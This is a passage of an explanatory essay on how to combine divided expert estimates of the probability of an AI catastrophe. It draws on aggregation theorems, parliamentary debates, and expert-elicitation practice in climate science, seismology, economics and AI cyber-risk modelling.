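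*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) reached a similar result without assuming that the group pools beliefs and values separately. Mongin required the group's preferences to satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for a rational individual and to follow any preference that all members share. Unless some members' opinions are weighted combinations of others', the group must copy one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stronger Pareto principle, which also lets one person's preference decide when everybody else is indifferent, no rule meets the requirements.

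Mongin (2015) says in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay written in 1997, that most writers on these theorems would rather give up the Pareto principle than stop averaging. Mongin argues for giving it up with the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end a backward way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and holds that an international organisation should not treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

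*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling off the duel at 0, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. Both therefore prefer to fight, though they can't both be right about their chances. The paper restricts the Pareto principle to choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities. If everyone is indifferent between two options of that kind, society must be indifferent too. This weaker principle holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its values are a weighted sum of their values. Further conditions are needed to make all the weights positive.

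This is a second argument for the linear pool, and the logarithmic pool fails the same test. When two people each gave catastrophe a 10% probability but divided it differently between takeover and misuse, logarithmic pooling produced a probability of 6.25%. A group that used this figure would misprice a bet on catastrophe, even though both members had put the probability at 10%.

The theorem also implies that a government can reject the treaty without ignoring any agreement that should bind it, though it doesn't prove that the treaty is bad. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes counting agreement only when some shared belief would lead everyone to the same choice. A would support the treaty only if the probability of a long pause were above 75%, and B only if it were below 25%, so no shared probability would lead both to support it, and their agreement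 amounts to a bet against each other. If each valued the disappointing outcome at −0.5 instead of −3, both would support the treaty at 50%, and so would a government that averaged their probabilities. Organisers of a campaign to restrict AI could ask its supporters whether they would all back it under some shared belief.

Averaging can also fail when people hold private information. In another of Mongin's examples, 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw one ball, look at it and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the two of them together drew an even number of white balls. A person who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, every average of their answers is 10%. But the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly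 even. If they heard each other's answers, both would change theirs to 100%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same objection to the weaker Pareto principle, which can commit society to a choice that everyone would reject after sharing what they know.

Linear averaging also fails when the group has to revise its opinion. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) requires the group to maximise expected value and to update as one rational person would. Given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, the only rules that meet both requirements average values linearly and pool probabilities geometrically. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) gives society a set of weighted averages rather than a single average.

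### Whether governments should use the numbers at all

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy shouldn't rely on these figures at all. They say a legitimate government must justify limiting people's freedom, and a probability isn't a justification unless somebody can explain where it came from. They consider three ways to support a probability and reject each for AI.

The first is past frequency, which insurers use when they estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change their answer by 20%. Human extinction by AI has no comparable records. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

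A reliable theory could replace records. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to cause one. AI risk depends on technological progress and on governments, and no such theory exists for either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the upper quartile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'.

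A good forecasting record might justify trusting someone's judgment without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can for small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. These figures depend on true probabilities being spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. Testing them on 300 unlikely events would work much better. If each event really had a 1% chance and the events were independent, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. Such a test could expose a habit of exaggerating small risks, but not an error specific to AI.

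Narayanan and Kapoor think pooling can't fix the estimates, because forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. They conclude that survey aggregates "should be ignored by policymakers".

Even good data may not help much in estimating extinction risk, as titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers have recorded deaths in over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the numbers follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years, but a slight downward curve in the trend would make the answer at least 1,000 times lower. titotal also describes the common mistake of answering 5% out of humility about a subject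 one knows nothing about. For a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, that answer would be far above the best scientific estimate of about 0.007%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If a government values a life at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $50 billion measure that prevented extinction would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above 0.00006%. The expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and the expert who puts it at 25% would both approve the measure, so the choice of pooling rule would no longer matter. The decision would depend on whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten million, and surveys are least reliable for probabilities that small.

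Several readers commented on AI as Normal Technology that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging how likely a danger is. Preparing for one danger leaves less money for others, so any set of priorities implies something about how likely each one is. One reader added that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%, and that numbers are the easiest way for researchers to say which they mean. Another asked whether policymakers should ignore national security experts who gave a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons next year, since most of the essay's arguments would apply to that estimate too.

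Readers also objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Part of their answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, and another reader supported it by pointing out that restrictions could have enormous downsides. But the principle is about who has to persuade whom, and a government can follow it while believing that the risk is 10%.

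The essay makes a strong case against treating a survey average as a measurement, but a weaker one for ignoring the average. A government that declines the $50 billion measure is acting as it would if the risk were below 5%, whatever its reasons. Cheap policies that work across a range of estimates avoid the need to pool them. A $500 million measure that prevented the $1 trillion catastrophe would be worth its cost whether the risk was 0.1% or 25%. An estimate of the risk matters most for costly proposals, such as a moratorium on superintelligence.

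### How politicians have used the figures

The House of Lords debated such a moratorium on January 29, 2026. Hansard (2026), the official record of the UK Parliament, shows Lord Strasburger using pooled figures to argue for one. He said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and that "reviews of expert reviews" suggested a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. He added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry.

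The figures are less reliable than they sound. In the 2023 survey, such researchers were a majority on some questions but not on others. Strasburger named no source for the range of 5% to 20%. The medians and means for the 2023 survey's three direct questions run from 5% to 19.4%, so a range like that could come from a single survey, depending on the question's wording and whether the median or the mean is reported.

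With a threshold of 1%, none of this matters much, because every estimate in the range meets it. Strasburger needed only the claim that the risk isn't tiny. His argument was weaker in moving from the size of the risk to the moratorium, which he called "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones agreed about the danger and thought a moratorium highly desirable, but impossible in the short term because the United States would not cooperate. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. If the risk is 10% and a moratorium has a one-in-twenty chance of holding, it reduces the risk by at most half a percentage point. The comparison with aviation leaves out this problem, because a regulator who finds a 1% risk can ground the plane.

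Politicians also quote individuals' estimates. In a Lords debate on January 8, a speaker said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25% (Hansard, 2026). Amodei's range was not specifically for extinction.

Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's 10–20% at a 2026 panel of American and Chinese scientists. The panelists were asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that all four agreed such warnings were not overstated, and that the physicist Max Tegmark put the risk higher. Answers to that question can show that the panelists didn't think the figure was too high, but not what figures they would have given themselves.

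The House of Lords Library's briefing for the January 8 debate gives no probability. It explains how people might lose control of AI and says that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk, which makes it hard for policymakers to address. It lists proposals ranging from mandatory testing before release to a ban on superintelligence. Leaving out a number avoids misleading readers with a spurious figure such as 10%, but a minister choosing between testing and a ban would still have to decide how likely the danger is.

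## How other fields report divided experts, and proposals for AI

Officials who license nuclear plants or plan for climate change have had to act on divided expert advice for decades. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) trace the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment to a 1975 reactor safety study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which found that experts disagreed widely. Some fields now combine their experts' answers and others show them separately, depending mostly on why the experts disagree and whether anyone can test them.

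### Climate science

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, warned climate researchers that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If eight of ten modellers treat clouds in the same way because they trained together, equal weighting gives that treatment a probability of 80%, whatever the evidence for it. An analyst can instead work through a decision separately with each expert's figures. If they all lead to the same choice, the analyst doesn't need to combine them. Otherwise, a combined figure hides how much the choice depends on which expert one trusts.

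The engineer Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on several studies of climate experts, reviewed expert elicitation in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that review, Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of experts' judgments than to combine them. When experts use very different models of the science, the combination may not represent anyone's opinion. Likewise, the 12% average of the AI skeptics and the concerned represented neither group's opinion.

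Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* includes the example of a 2007 study of the Atlantic Ocean circulation that helps keep Europe warm. Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues asked 12 climate scientists how likely the circulation was to collapse. For 4°C of warming by 2100, eight of them put the probability of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three of those eight put it above 40%. A consensus statement that collapse was unlikely would have hidden those three answers. Morgan also found that the consensus ranges of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were often narrower than the ranges individual scientists gave, and advised the panel to question its authors separately before they start working together.

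These interviews are done much more carefully than a typical survey of p(doom). Morgan gives the example of a colleague who says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

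Morgan doubts that even very knowledgeable people have predictive expertise about some subjects, especially when the outcome depends on how people behave. By that standard, an AI researcher might be a good judge of what a model will be able to do, but not of whether governments will restrict it in time.

### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke's method combines experts' estimates, giving the most weight to the experts who do best on test questions. The analyst asks about the quantities of interest and about test quantities from the same field, whose values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts give a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

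An expert who judges these ranges well should miss about one time in ten. On ten questions, such an expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The method uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score, then multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude and the second score by a factor of only about three, so experts can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges. Experts with accuracy scores below a cutoff get no weight.

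Rothlisberger and colleagues used the method in 2012 to estimate the damage that invasive species arriving by ship do to the Great Lakes. Their nine experts answered 13 test questions, such as the size of the 2006 commercial fish catch, which government agencies had not yet published. One expert received 65% of the weight, another 35%, and the other seven none. Equal weighting gave similar median estimates of the damage, but its ranges were 34% wider on average.

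In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of about 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Reputation was little help in identifying the accurate ones. Burgman and colleagues found in 2011 that experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications, but not performance. This is a reason to be cautious about lists of p(doom) estimates, which tend to feature famous people.

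When Colson and Cooke set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence that skill on some test questions carries over to others. There is much less evidence that it carries over to the questions that matter, because researchers later observed the true answers to those questions in only two of 45 earlier studies and in none of these 33.

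Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' estimates across 49 studies. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions reduced prediction error by 58% when experts were weighted by their performance on test questions. Weighting them equally, which requires no test questions, still reduced it by 29%. Surveys of AI risk could therefore gain from asking for ranges when they ask about quantities, such as the year in which AI will match human researchers.

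An organiser could also test AI experts on next year's benchmark results and weight each expert's p(doom) by their score. But Colson and Cooke say people will reject the weights unless they believe the test questions measure the relevant ability, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The method also gave all the weight to a single expert in 13 of the 33 studies. If that happened on a panel whose estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, the pooled figure could be either 0.1% or 50%, depending on who did best on a dozen benchmark questions.

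Colson and Cooke report a rule for when to use expert judgment. The ideal subject is something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The behaviour of a god is unsuitable because no field has relevant measurements. The risk of an AI catastrophe seems to fall between these, since researchers can measure what AI systems do in tests but have no measurements of anything like a takeover.

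### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

Engineers who design a nuclear plant have to decide how strong an earthquake it must withstand, so they can't just report a range. Seismologists estimate how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given amount, but different models of the geology give different answers, which in the past led to disputes over plant design. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that studies differed because of the procedures analysts followed rather than technical differences. They therefore give detailed advice on procedure, including who should be responsible for integrating the experts' views.

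An NRC glossary describes the aim as representing the centre, body and range of views in an "informed technical community", which is broader than averaging the views of the participating experts. This community is a hypothetical group of specialists who are all familiar with the project's data. Under the newer guidance in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018), analysts try to capture the range of technically defensible interpretations, so they focus less on who holds a view and more on whether the evidence supports it.

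Analysts place the rival models on the branches of a logic tree and give each branch a weight. Suppose a model with 60% of the weight puts the annual chance of shaking beyond the plant's design at 1 in 10,000, and a model with 40% puts it at 1 in 100,000. The weighted average is about 1 in 16,000. This is a linear pool, but reviewers can see both branches and challenge the weights. Weighting models instead of people also keeps a model from gaining weight just because many of the experts use it.

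AI researchers could build a similar tree with branches for how hard it is to control advanced AI. Setting the weights would be difficult because they have no equivalent of seismologists' records of past earthquakes. Even in seismology, a careful process can go wrong. *Weighing Scientists* quotes a critique published in *Nature* of a method that has each expert predict the range of opinion across the whole field. The method produced a huge spread, and once implied that the earthquake risk was higher in Switzerland than in California.

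### Economists' discount rates

Experts can also disagree about values. To compare the cost of climate policy now with its benefits later, a government needs a discount rate, the annual rate at which it marks down future benefits. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate to use for climate projects. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

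Weitzman averaged the present values implied by economists' discount rates, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose one economist says 1% and another says 7%. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $1,200 at 7%, so the average of the two values is about $185,000. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same result, while the average rate of 4% would give only about $20,000. Low rates increasingly dominate the average value as the horizon lengthens, so Weitzman recommended a rate that falls over time, almost to zero for the distant future.

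Mark Freeman and Ben Groom objected in *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015) that the right method depends on what the economists meant. If their answers express ethical views about how much future people's interests should count, asking more economists won't remove the differences, and Weitzman's method is appropriate. If the answers are forecasts of future interest rates, much of the spread is forecasting error, which partly cancels when many forecasts are combined. The discount rate should then fall more slowly than under Weitzman's method. In the example, if 1% and 7% were typical of a large set of independent, unbiased forecasts, the true rate would almost certainly be close to 4%, and the benefit would be worth about $20,000.

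Surveys of AI risk can mix forecasts with values too. Two people may both expect a future in which humans live comfortably but AI systems make all the important decisions. If only one of them considers this "extremely bad", their probabilities for an extremely bad outcome will differ even though their forecasts are the same. Averaging the two numbers would make an ethical disagreement look like uncertainty about the future.

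### Separating evidence from ignorance

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the disagreement about losing control of AI in words and gives no pooled probability. This avoids a misleading average, but people can interpret the same word very differently. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency science board gave numerical meanings to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of 10,000.

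*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts for more numbers instead. Lohn's example is a die on which you have seen only three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could have stars too, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

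For AI, each expert divides 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the share given to certainty that it will happen, and plausibility is that share plus the share given to ignorance. For the die, the three shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose they are ignorance. Each expert is then like a witness who has a small chance of being reliable and otherwise tells us nothing. The combined belief is the chance that at least one is reliable:

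1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%.

Plausibility is 100%, because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

Now suppose each expert's remaining weight goes to no catastrophe. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 3/71, or 4.2%, for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and so moves 70% of each answer to ignorance.

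| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is below both experts' figures because the calculation treats each figure as independent evidence against catastrophe. It equals the multiplicative pool, so it has the same problem of depending on unknown priors. If the experts had started from 5% instead of 50%, the same reports would imply 46%.

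The choice matters even more with more experts. If ten independent experts all say 15%, the combined belief is 80% when the remaining 85% is ignorance, but Dempster's rule gives about three in a hundred million when it is certainty against. Both rules require independent evidence, which people who have read the same articles about AI don't have. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests pooling the three numbers logarithmically. With the 30% reliable experts, this gives a belief of 5.2%.

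Lohn's reason for preferring this pool contains an error. The brief defines external Bayesianity as getting the same answer whatever order one combines the experts in, but the term means getting the same answer whether one pools before or after everyone updates on the same evidence. The order of experts also doesn't distinguish linear from logarithmic pooling. If each expert keeps the same final weight, both methods give the same answer in any order. If one instead combines two experts equally and then gives a third half the weight, the order can change either result.

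The brief also reinterprets the median estimates of 0.1% from the skeptics and 25% from the concerned. Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability by dividing the certainty for catastrophe by the total certainty for and against it, as with the die, so many different sets of numbers give the same probability.

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
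|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.9% |
| Concerned, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the groups have the same belief in catastrophe although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn doesn't think it describes the actual groups. The groups' arguments suggest that the concerned see more evidence for catastrophe and the skeptics see more against it. Nobody asked either group for the three numbers.

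The conversion is also fragile when ignorance is high. In the second row, the formula uses the 0.2% of evidence to divide the 99.8% of ignorance, which gives a probability of 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 50%.

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. In a famous example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excludes. Lohn adds that belief and plausibility still put numbers on something unknowable, and may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. The main aim of using them is to communicate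 risk better.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could show whether a 10% estimate rests on a detailed argument or on not knowing what to think. But they would not always settle a decision. With a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, a government would still not know whether the risk exceeds the 5% at which a $50 billion measure becomes worth its cost.

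### Estimates of single steps

Researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI have pooled expert estimates for a much narrower subject, cyberattacks that use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It breaks each one down into the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers use historical data and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI.

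Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give an example question in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*: if a particular coding task is the hardest that a language model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed in developing a certain type of malware? The tasks come from two benchmarks, one of hacking-competition problems and one of real software vulnerabilities. All the experts therefore judged the same level of AI capability, and none had to guess when AI would reach it. They answered in two rounds, using a version of the Delphi method.

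Morgan warns against feeding combined estimates into a non-linear model, such as one that multiplies its factors. As with the licensing law, multiplying the averages does not give the average of the products. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by running the whole model separately on each expert's answers and mixing the results with equal weight. This is a linear pool, and it keeps each expert's answers together, which Bates's simulation of AI risk did not do.

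Specific questions also make mistakes easier to catch. Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This was a very small test, but nobody could run it on p(doom), because there is no accepted figure to falsify.

The experts still made errors and disagreed. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, and the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet,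 and publish them so that other experts can identify where they disagree.

Murray and colleagues hope to extend the method to loss of control, but note that this risk has no baseline, because people can't lose control of AI in a world without AI. They considered methods like Lohn's but chose ordinary probabilities, partly because the alternatives can be hard to compute. Their models cover the next 12 months and probably underestimate the risk when a few rare events could cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such extreme losses separately, and any estimate of extinction risk would have to come from those separate models.
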